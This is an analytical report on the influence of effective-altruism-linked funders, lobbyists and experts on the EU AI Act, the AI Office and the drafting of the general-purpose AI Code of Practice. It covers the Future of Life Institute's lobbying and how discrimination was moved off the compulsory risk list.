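# Effective altruism-linked advocates and experts in EU AI policy: the AI Act, the AI Office and the Code of Practice

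## Effective altruism and the EU bodies that regulate advanced AI

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, became law in 2024. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break its rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. People who fear that such models could cause a catastrophe have taken part at every stage. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, began lobbying on the law in 2021. Outside experts with similar concerns helped draft the Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, and others now work for or advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Some of these people have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Journalists, members of the European Parliament, companies and civil-society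 groups have asked how much influence they have, whether they are independent, and whether their concerns displace other people's.

### The movement and its money

Effective altruism (EA) goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the idea was to calculate which causes save the most lives per dollar.

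Coefficient Giving (2025), a large American grantmaker, judges any cause by how many individuals it affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much difference more money would make. These tests help explain why part of the movement turned to AI. An AI catastrophe could affect everyone alive, and the field of AI safety was tiny when the grantmaker began to fund it in 2015. Coefficient Giving also argues that competing companies spend too little on safety because a company that builds a more capable model collects the reward at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. Many EA adherents go further and believe that advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless researchers find ways to make it follow human instructions and values.

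It is harder to show whether the money helps, because nobody can count averted catastrophes the way a malaria programme can count deaths. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness estimates are less useful for such goals and that it relies more on qualitative judgement. The case for prioritising AI therefore rests on forecasts and argument more than the case for a vaccine does, and someone who shares the movement's aim can reasonably reject it. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis in the movement but is not the same thing as the movement, and that global health has for many years received much more money.

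Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it has helped them give away more than $4 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the EA community among the recipients. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the movement's online forum, estimates that the organisation gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, out of around $1 billion in total, and will give $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. These figures are best guesses from public information. If they are roughly right, Robinson's point about global health may soon no longer hold for the movement's best-known funder.

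Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects and assesses applications on behalf of donors. Its main round for 2026 came to $63.64 million, more than double the upper end of its estimate, and many of the grants combine Tallinn's money with Moskovitz's. According to the *Bulletin*, Tallinn's regulatory priorities include liability laws, labelling requirements, certification of data centres and off-switches. The same digest lists smaller sums for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors (about $60 million in 2025), and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit (about $30 million). It also covers Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation, so a grant for AI safety is not necessarily EA money.

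### What counts as a link

In 2026 the movement's name became a term of abuse in American politics. The US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and his under secretary Emil Michael called its ideology dangerous. A White House memo mocked its followers' interest in animal welfare, accusing them of putting "shrimp over families". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described EA-tied organisations as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" seeking tougher AI rules. Nolan and Forlini read the campaign as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The label now carries these associations in European debates too, but the Brussels dispute over the movement predates the American campaign, and some of the critics there want stricter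 AI rules.

The movement has no leader or spokesperson, so it helps to specify how a person is connected to it. Some people call themselves effective altruists, some receive the movement's money directly or through an employer, and some have worked for one of its organisations or gone through its training programmes. Self-identification is the clearest connection, but it is often disputed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a reputation as a key figure in the movement's early days but, as eNCA notes, now distances himself from it.

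In an invented example, Marta, a biologist at a university in Lisbon, tests whether chatbots could help an amateur make a pathogen. Coefficient Giving pays for two of her doctoral students. This funding is her only link to effective altruism, as she has never called herself an effective altruist, worked for an EA organisation or taken one of its courses. If she advises the Commission on biological risks, she should disclose the funding because she may hope for another grant, but it does not show what she believes. Her colleague Jonas has no link to the movement, since he lives on a state salary and has never had contact with it, yet he is far more frightened of AI than she is.

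Jonas's fears are too common to identify him as an effective altruist. In a *Politico* poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of American respondents said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Funding is not a reliable sign of belief either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets its assessors back applications outside its donors' priorities, and its 2026 grants include $142,000 for the European Center for Not-For-Profit Law, a civil-liberties group, $170,000 for a laboratory at the Technical University of Munich, and $295,000 for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank on marriage and family life.

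### How the AI Act came about

The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally drafts the proposal for a new EU law. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then each work out their amendments. Negotiators from all three institutions settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result.

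The AI Act took three years to pass. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) traces its course. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 was essentially a product-safety law that sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, impose heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, require only transparency for some others, and require nothing for the rest. A model that can write a poem, screen a job applicant and debug software has no single use, and so no obvious place in such a scheme. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Parliament's text of June 2023 was the first to take full account of models like it. That text also moved the law towards a fundamental-rights approach, the view that AI rules should first address harms such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy. Several governments, including those of France, Germany,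 Italy and Spain, resisted in the autumn trilogues. A 36-hour session ended in a deal on 8 December 2023. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed in May.

Gstrein and colleagues call the AI Act a hybrid, mostly product safety with some protection of rights. They suspect that legislators at some point gave up on technical detail for the most capable models and simply gave the executive the means to investigate. Until December 2023, lobbyists had to win over the Parliament, the Council or the Commission. Much of what the law requires in practice was worked out later, in guidelines and in a code that outside experts drafted, so those documents are also places to look for influence.

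### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 3 of the Act, a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model shows "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication.

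Providers of GPAI models must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Some of these requirements are relaxed for open-source releases. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

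Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The legal definition depends on "high-impact capabilities", which a model has if it is at least as capable as the current leading models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. The harm can be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In its notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

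Capabilities are hard to measure, and lawmakers wanted a number that a company could know in advance, so they chose training compute. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would take less than twelve days to do that many.

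The threshold measures training compute, not danger, and a provider can contest its consequences. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 outside experts. It must change the threshold when the state of the art requires. Gstrein and colleagues find the general criteria vague and the number overly precise. This leaves officials and their advisers considerable room for judgement.

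### The Code of Practice and the powers behind it

The voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, turns the Act's general duties into specific measures. Companies that sign can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code. Others must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate, which means more paperwork and less legal certainty. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, while the chapter on safety and security concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

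Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that enforcement relies on the Code in practice, even though the Code is voluntary. In Lena's view the Code is also loose, because companies still largely decide what information is relevant and how much justification is enough, so a provider can meet the requirements and disclose little. If this is right, the people who drafted the Code had real influence over the AI companies but left them much of the discretion.

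The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to correct a failing or reduce a risk, and in serious cases request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

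Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may extend to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission may also tell the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. However, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

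### Three charges and what would support them

Critics of the EA-linked presence in Brussels make three charges, often in one breath. They need different proof.

The claim of undue influence is that people with EA links gained more say over the rules than a fair and open process would have given them. Meeting records can show that they had access to officials, but not that they influenced the rules. A stronger sign would be a provision that first appears in a lobby group's paper, later turns up in the law, and has no other sponsor among governments, companies or campaigners. Even that would show only successful lobbying, which is legal and which every side attempts. Calling it undue would require further evidence, such as concealed funding or officials shutting out rival voices.

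The charge that experts lack independence concerns their jobs, funding and investments. One version is that they depend on philanthropists with firm views on regulation. Another is that they are too close to the AI companies, where many EA adherents work. Some people have ties to both philanthropy and the companies. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose partnership with Good Ventures grew into Coefficient Giving. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. EU rules deal mainly with ties to companies. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a member of the Scientific Panel may not be an employee of an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rules contain no matching bar on foundation grants. However, panel members must declare any interests that others could reasonably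 see as compromising their independence, including those of close relatives, and the Commission must publish the declarations. A declared grant shows a tie to a funder but is weak evidence of bias on its own. An undeclared grant or shareholding, or advice that shifted to suit a funder, would be serious evidence for the charge.

The complaint about wrong priorities comes mostly from people who favour a fundamental-rights approach. They hold that attention to hypothetical catastrophes crowds out harms that AI already does. Listing loss of control as a systemic risk does not establish this, since threats to fundamental rights are listed too. Better evidence would be a visible trade-off, such as drafters making work on discrimination optional while keeping work on catastrophe compulsory, or the AI Office hiring for one and neglecting the other. Even then the cause would need checking, because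 a gap in the Act's protection of rights may have had nothing to do with fear of extinction. Gstrein and colleagues report that in the 2023 trilogues, national governments' more industry-friendly position conflicted with Parliament's rights-centred text, and the GPAI requirements came out somewhat relaxed.

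## The Future of Life Institute's lobbying on the AI Act, 2021–2024

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that aims to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, chiefly AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded it in 2014, and Jaan Tallinn has sat on its board from the start. It began lobbying in Brussels in mid-2021, soon after the Commission proposed the AI Act, mainly for the law to cover general-purpose AI and for a wider ban on AI that manipulates people. The final Act partly meets both demands, so the institute is a good case for testing the charge of undue influence.

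### A small office with a large endowment

The Brussels team began with Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk. Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, started in May 2021 and ran European policy. Uuk, a policy researcher, had studied trustworthy AI for the Commission and worked on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. By late 2022 the team had three members.

Lobbying figures for 2021–2024 are scarce. Groups that call themselves non-commercial have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, a data card on another nonprofit. But the institute declared €446,619 for 2024, including salaries and fees to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors, according to the EU Transparency Register statement quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. The same wiki page cites the register's headcount as of March 2026 as six lobbyists,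 equal to 3.25 full-time posts. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page for 2024 puts its worldwide spending that year at $17 million, about half of it grants to other organisations, so EU lobbying took roughly 3% of the total.

Elon Musk paid for the institute's first grant programme. In March 2023 Reuters reported (via ThePrint) that the EU register listed three main funders: the Musk Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Founders Pledge, which Reuters called an effective altruism group. The largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values his 2021 gift at $665.8 million. Part of it serves as an endowment, and the institute now refuses money from AI companies, including Musk's.

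The institute says Buterin has no role in its decisions, and his own conduct supports this. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reported that he said in 2026 that his gift did not mean he agreed with the institute's current political stance. He warned that big political campaigns for AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a backlash. Tallinn, by contrast, is both a past donor and one of the five directors who oversee policy.

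The source of the newer money is less clear. The Future of Life Institute received about €38.5 million in donations in 2025, nearly all from the Lightcone Foundation, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Yet the institute's *Finances* page for 2025 describes limited fundraising and a shortfall covered by "funds functioning as an endowment". The two accounts are consistent if the foundation holds endowment money, but the register entry gives only the foundation's name.

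The institute also runs *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a website with the text of the law, analysis, and a tool that helps companies work out their duties. Its home page advertises a newsletter with over 40,000 subscribers as "the go-to resource for EU policymakers". The site's name makes it easy to mistake for an official or neutral reference, although a line at the foot of the home page names the institute as publisher. Even if all its summaries are fair, the site gives a lobby group a standing with officials that position papers alone would not.

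### Politico's profile and the link to effective altruism

In November 2022 Politico profiled the institute under the headline "Stop the killer robots! Musk-backed lobbyists fight to save Europe from bad AI". According to a summary of the article by NEWS.am, an Armenian outlet, the institute had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act over the previous year, and Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side. Politico saw the institute's links to Musk and to effective altruism as liabilities. Musk was laying off much of Twitter's staff, which could make lawmakers nervous about meeting a group he had funded. Some people also worried that the institute's interest in unlikely threats would distract from more pressing problems.

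Kai Zenner, an adviser to the centre-right MEP Axel Voss, called the lobbyists "rather pragmatic" and credited them with legal and technical expertise. He found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology" but thought they raised many good points. Zenner's opinion carries weight because he worked on the Act inside Parliament, but he was not impartial, since Voss had already proposed a version of the institute's main demand.

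The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* denies any affiliation with effective altruism or with longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority. The institute has nonetheless taken money from Founders Pledge and $1.9 million from Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), the movement's best-known funder, and it has recruited within the movement. In January 2022 Brakel and Uuk advertised a job on their team in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the movement's online forum. Neither man called himself an effective altruist in the thread, but when asked how soon AI would show superintelligent behaviour across many fields, one of them said he was happy to leave such questions to "other people in this community" and let them guide the team's work.

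They told that audience that their first priority in Europe was to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". The *About us* page on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website lists the corresponding priority as to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". The softer wording suits general readers, though a critic could fairly call it coy. It hardly concealed the institute's concern, since the same page refers to "extreme risks" and the forum thread was public.

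### General-purpose AI enters the law

The table shows how each institution's text treated the two subjects.

| Text | General-purpose AI | Manipulative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No specific rules | Bans subliminal techniques that distort behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm |
| Council position, December 2022 | Applies some high-risk requirements, but leaves the details to the Commission | Still limited to subliminal techniques, but covers their effects as well as their purpose |
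| Parliament position, June 2023 | Sets duties for foundation models without classing them all as high-risk | Adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and covers any significant harm |
| Final Act, 2024 | Sets duties for all general-purpose models and extra ones for those with systemic risk | Close to Parliament's version |

The Future of Life Institute published its first position paper in August 2021 and proposed detailed amendments the following March. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) called for providers of general-purpose systems to meet the Act's standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, assess foreseeable misuse, and submit to an outside check before putting a system on the market.

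The Future of Life Institute argued that one flawed model can spread its fault through many products. Researchers had found anti-Muslim bias in one such model, and a European firm that built on it could unknowingly carry the bias into news articles or teaching materials. If the law did not cover the model's developer, the firm would be responsible for a system it could not inspect. Accepting this argument did not require believing in an AI catastrophe. Uuk made a similar case in an op-ed with Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. *The EU AI law will not be future-proof…* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) warned that the original exclusion endangered fundamental rights as well as safety.

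Others already wanted the same change. In its amendments, the institute credited not only Voss but also ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI. At a parliamentary hearing on 21 March 2022, ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller, compared general-purpose AI to a chemical whose maker remains responsible even without knowing its eventual use. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, objected that the Act assumed one system, one risk and one user. Tegmark and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell also spoke at the hearing, according to Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*. Russell's support was less independent than Muller's or Renda's, because the institute had developed its position in close consultation with the Berkeley research centre he leads.

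In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council's meetings, proposed extending the Act to general-purpose systems. The institute announced in its newsletter that "France backs major FLI position" (Jones, 2022, *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*). The newsletter also mentions a workshop that the institute had just held for parliamentary assistants. The institute's team had been in contact with the French government by January. This sequence is consistent with influence but does not show that the lobbying changed the French government's position. Eighteen months later France was among the governments resisting rules on such systems.

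The Council's position of December 2022 covered general-purpose AI, as the institute wanted, but postponed the substance of the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates business lobbying, saw this as a win for the companies. Its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) concluded that a "lobby blitz" had led both the Council and Parliament to put off deciding how to regulate general-purpose AI. Politico, by contrast, portrayed Google and Microsoft as the losing side. Each account is partly right, since the companies had failed to keep general-purpose AI out of the Council's text but had gained time and a chance to shape the details.

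### The 2023 fight over foundation models

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the postponement hard to maintain. In March 2023 Parliament's lead MEPs on the act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this would catch many harmless activities. Parliament settled on duties for providers of "foundation models", large models that other developers can adapt to many purposes. Providers would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

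In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked negotiators to go further than Parliament and extend its proposed duties to all general-purpose systems, arguing that a company could otherwise escape them by selling its model directly and not letting other firms build on it. They also wanted providers to run bank-style checks on who their customers were and how they used the model. They still cited bias and disinformation, but now added that AI could help small groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

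Companies lobbied in the opposite direction. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes their requests, based on documents from the Swedish government. Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft sought to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models not placed on the market. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

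In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, recounts how European firms, including Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, also lobbied their governments. He gives a central role to Cédric O, a former French digital minister who handled Mistral's EU relations. The talks stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

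O called Parliament's provisions "counterproductive" and said they effectively prohibited "the emergence of European [Large Language Models]". He also helped initiate an open letter in which 150 European companies predicted disproportionate compliance costs, legal liability and a productivity gap with the United States. These objections concerned competitiveness, and in making them O did not blame the rules on fear of catastrophe.

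Brakel and Uuk had answered the economic argument in July. They argued that investment, computing power and talent would decide Europe's future in AI, and that good rules could give European developers a reputation for safety. They cited aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year. The comparison shows that a heavily regulated industry can grow, but airlines were already established, whereas Mistral was a few months old. In November the institute also rejected replacing binding rules with voluntary codes. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* warned that this could turn the law into "a paper tiger" and insisted that "controls begin upstream, not downstream".

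The December deal kept binding duties for every general-purpose model, despite the three governments' opposition in November, but it included much less than the institute had requested. Providers do not need outside approval before releasing a model, they have no general duty to monitor their customers, and the AI Office is part of the Commission rather than the separate agency that Brakel and Uuk had proposed.

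### The ban on manipulative AI

The Commission's proposal would have banned AI that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort behaviour in a harmful way. In the Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), Uuk pointed out that a stimulus normally counts as subliminal only if it lasts less than 50 milliseconds. He imagined a system that uses sensors to detect when someone is thirsty and then shows them a soft-drink advertisement. The person sees the advertisement clearly, so the ban would not apply, even if they don't know that the system timed it to their thirst.

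Uuk recommended removing the word "subliminal" and adding harm to society, such as damage to elections, to the harms that would trigger the ban. Few of these ideas were unique to the institute. His paper cites submissions from August 2021 in which the consumer organisation BEUC asked for protection against societal harm and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, asked for the subliminal requirement to be dropped. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, had observed that many systems would target groups rather than individuals. Google and Facebook had complained that "subliminal" was unclear, and the legal scholar Cohen (2023) later called it "a highly ambiguous category".

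By November 2022 Tudorache was pushing for a broader ban, and Parliament adopted one. The final Article 5 still mentions subliminal techniques but also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. A provider can break the ban without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. BEUC had requested this, with the institute's endorsement. The article protects individuals and groups from significant harm, but legislators did not add the institute's phrase "society at large". The thirsty consumer in Uuk's example would probably remain unprotected, since a soft drink seldom causes significant harm.

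### How much of this was the institute's doing?

The institute had far less money and access than its opponents. Corporate Europe Observatory put the technology sector's annual EU lobbying budget at €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. The 2023 figure is about 250 times what the institute declared for 2024, but it covers lobbying on every EU digital law, so the gap on the AI Act alone was smaller.

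Meeting records support this. MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to mid-October, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 12 were with civil society and 84 with industry, including ten with Google. These figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and MEPs do not report every meeting, but the imbalance is too large for ordinary gaps in the records to explain. The group judged in November 2023 that the companies had largely prevented rules on foundation models, but negotiators agreed on binding ones a month later.

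People hostile to the institute's outlook wanted the same law, which further weakens the claim. In March 2023 the institute organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that critics accused the institute of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of racist and sexist bias. One critic was Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper cited in the letter with Timnit Gebru and others.

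Gebru nonetheless helped to lead a 2023 brief that urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI. Her co-leads included Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief. They argued that developers must answer for their data and design choices, and that regulators cannot fix the resulting harms by regulating only the products built on a model. They also said developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. Brakel and Uuk criticised the same loophole three months after their organisation's letter had angered this camp.

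The two groups differed on how to check models. Brakel and Uuk wanted a certified outside body to approve each model, while the AI Now brief warned that narrow methods of evaluation could become a box-ticking exercise. But a coalition ranging from Mozilla and civil-liberties groups to people who fear extinction agreed on the basic question of scope. The institute had also backed an EDRi statement on bias, discrimination and fairness in 2021, which counts against the charge that its lobbying pushed those concerns aside.

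The case that the institute influenced the Act is strongest for the period before ChatGPT, when a small team with prepared amendments could matter most. Brakel and Uuk complained in January 2022 that very few people worked on their issues. They may well have brought forward a debate that legislators would have had to hold a year later because of ChatGPT. Even in that period, though, Voss, ALLAI and France also sponsored the central demand. The similarity between the institute's later drafting and the final law is weak evidence that the law's wording came from the institute. Its 2023 definition of general-purpose AI resembles the Act's, but Brakel and Uuk had assembled it from the Council's and Parliament's texts.

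## Who led the drafting of the Code of Practice, and the objections to them, 2024–2025

The AI Act's articles don't specify which systemic risks providers must assess or how, so the Code of Practice had to specify both. Thirteen unpaid outside experts wrote it between October 2024 and July 2025, which gave them a more direct role in the rules than any lobbyist had. Most of the criticism was about the text and the companies' access to it, and little was about the experts themselves.

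### How the AI Office chose them

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to apply by 25 August 2024 to lead one of four working groups. The office would judge them on their expertise, ability to run a large drafting process, and independence. They could have "no financial interest or other interest" that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any direct or indirect interest related to the Code. Experts could apply from anywhere in the world, whereas civil-society groups needed an EU presence even to take part in the drafting. The role took time every week for months, which favoured people whose employers would give them that time.

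Formally, the chairs' job was to combine other people's comments, but they had to decide which prevailed when comments conflicted, and the opening consultation alone drew 427 submissions. In *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, a Euronews op-ed published shortly before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer called the chairs the "de facto pen holders". The AI Office kept some control. The risk assessment group had to start from the office's proposed list of risks, and the office and a board of national representatives would decide whether the finished Code was adequate.

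The Commission named the thirteen at the end of September. The table lists their main posts, mostly as they appear in the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante Foundation); Alexander Peukert (Goethe University Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (Stanford); Céline Castets-Renard (University of Ottawa) |
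| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative); Alexander Zacherl (independent systems designer) |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI institute) | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center, a Berlin policy nonprofit); Nitarshan Rajkumar (doctoral candidate, Cambridge) |
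| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (Stanford) | Markus Anderljung (Center for a New American Security); Anka Reuel (doctoral candidate, Stanford) |

Several of the nine who led the three risk groups had worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Zacherl, who had earlier worked at DeepMind, helped build its technical team. Privitera was lead writer of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a review backed by 30 countries. Bengio had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter. Others had different backgrounds, including Ziosi, who had worked on algorithmic bias during her doctorate, and Schaake, a former MEP who wrote *The Tech Coup*, a book about the power of technology companies. None of these careers or opinions is in itself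 a link to effective altruism, and the Commission's biographies do not mention the movement.

The biographies also leave out who funded the experts' work and do not fully describe their employment. Anderljung's biography lists his role as deputy director of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, among his earlier jobs, but the speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, introduces him as "from GovAI".

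The chairs wrote in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the AI Office had selected them for their independence, "including absence of financial interests". The office could check this against their declarations, but under the call it only "might" publish them, a weaker commitment than the rule that later applied to the Scientific Panel. It is also unclear whether the office counted grants to an expert's employer as a financial interest, which matters to anyone concerned about philanthropic money.

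### What the three MEPs asked

A week before the appointments, Axel Voss of the centre-right EPP, Svenja Hahn of the liberal Renew group and Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens sent the Commission a written question. Kroet's *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* reports that they asked how the Commission was selecting the chairs and how the chairs could produce an adequate Code in so little time. Parltrack's *Written questions of Svenja HAHN* lists the question as "Appointment of Chairs and Vice-Chairs". The Commission named the thirteen experts before replying.

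The worry about procedure had some basis. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*, reported that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that the MEPs raised the leaders' "international expertise", which could mean they feared that too many of the leaders were foreign or that the leaders had too little experience abroad. None of these accounts mentions effective altruism or a fear that the chairs would worry too much about catastrophe.

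Voss, at least, is unlikely to have objected to foreigners as such, since Zenner, who runs his office, argued for including them. Zenner and Kutterer, a consultant who also advised the AI risk nonprofit SaferAI, wanted strong EU representation but also "a significant number" of internationally renowned experts. They pointed out that many leading specialists in AI safety live outside the EU and that the Act requires the drafters to take account of international approaches. They also expected non-European companies to accept a Code more readily if people those companies respected had written it.

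The Commission came close to this mixture. It listed ten of the thirteen experts under EU countries, but at least seven worked at universities in Britain, Canada or the United States. Anyone who thinks European rules should come from people who live under them could fairly object to this, but that objection is not necessarily about what the experts believed about AI.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

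The first two drafts required providers of systemic-risk models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third dropped that requirement but still required them to assess catastrophic risks. Critics who say the drafters had the wrong priorities can point to this change.

| Version | Risks that every provider must assess | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Compulsory | Provider may add it |
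| Second draft | The same, with automated AI research now part of "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Provider must consider adding it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Optional | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Provider must consider it | Provider must consider it |

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs asked readers what should make a risk "systemic" and which risks they should add to their list. Their own criteria, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), required a risk to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models and to have a significant impact. A risk was more likely to qualify if the harm could spread quickly, cascade through society or prove irreversible, or if a few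 people could cause it. The chairs also considered whether a model's provider could realistically assess the risk and whether it was recognised in major international documents.

These criteria fit a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic better than they fit discrimination, which usually accumulates slowly and depends on how another company uses the model. A critic could reasonably see a preoccupation with catastrophe in them. The choice of international documents was also somewhat circular, because two of the four examples the chairs gave were the report for which Privitera was lead writer and one by a United Nations advisory body on which Schaake sat. The chairs still kept discrimination on the compulsory list in that draft, but they described it as a product of a model's "propensities", which made it easier to remove if the test became whether a risk came from a model's capabilities.

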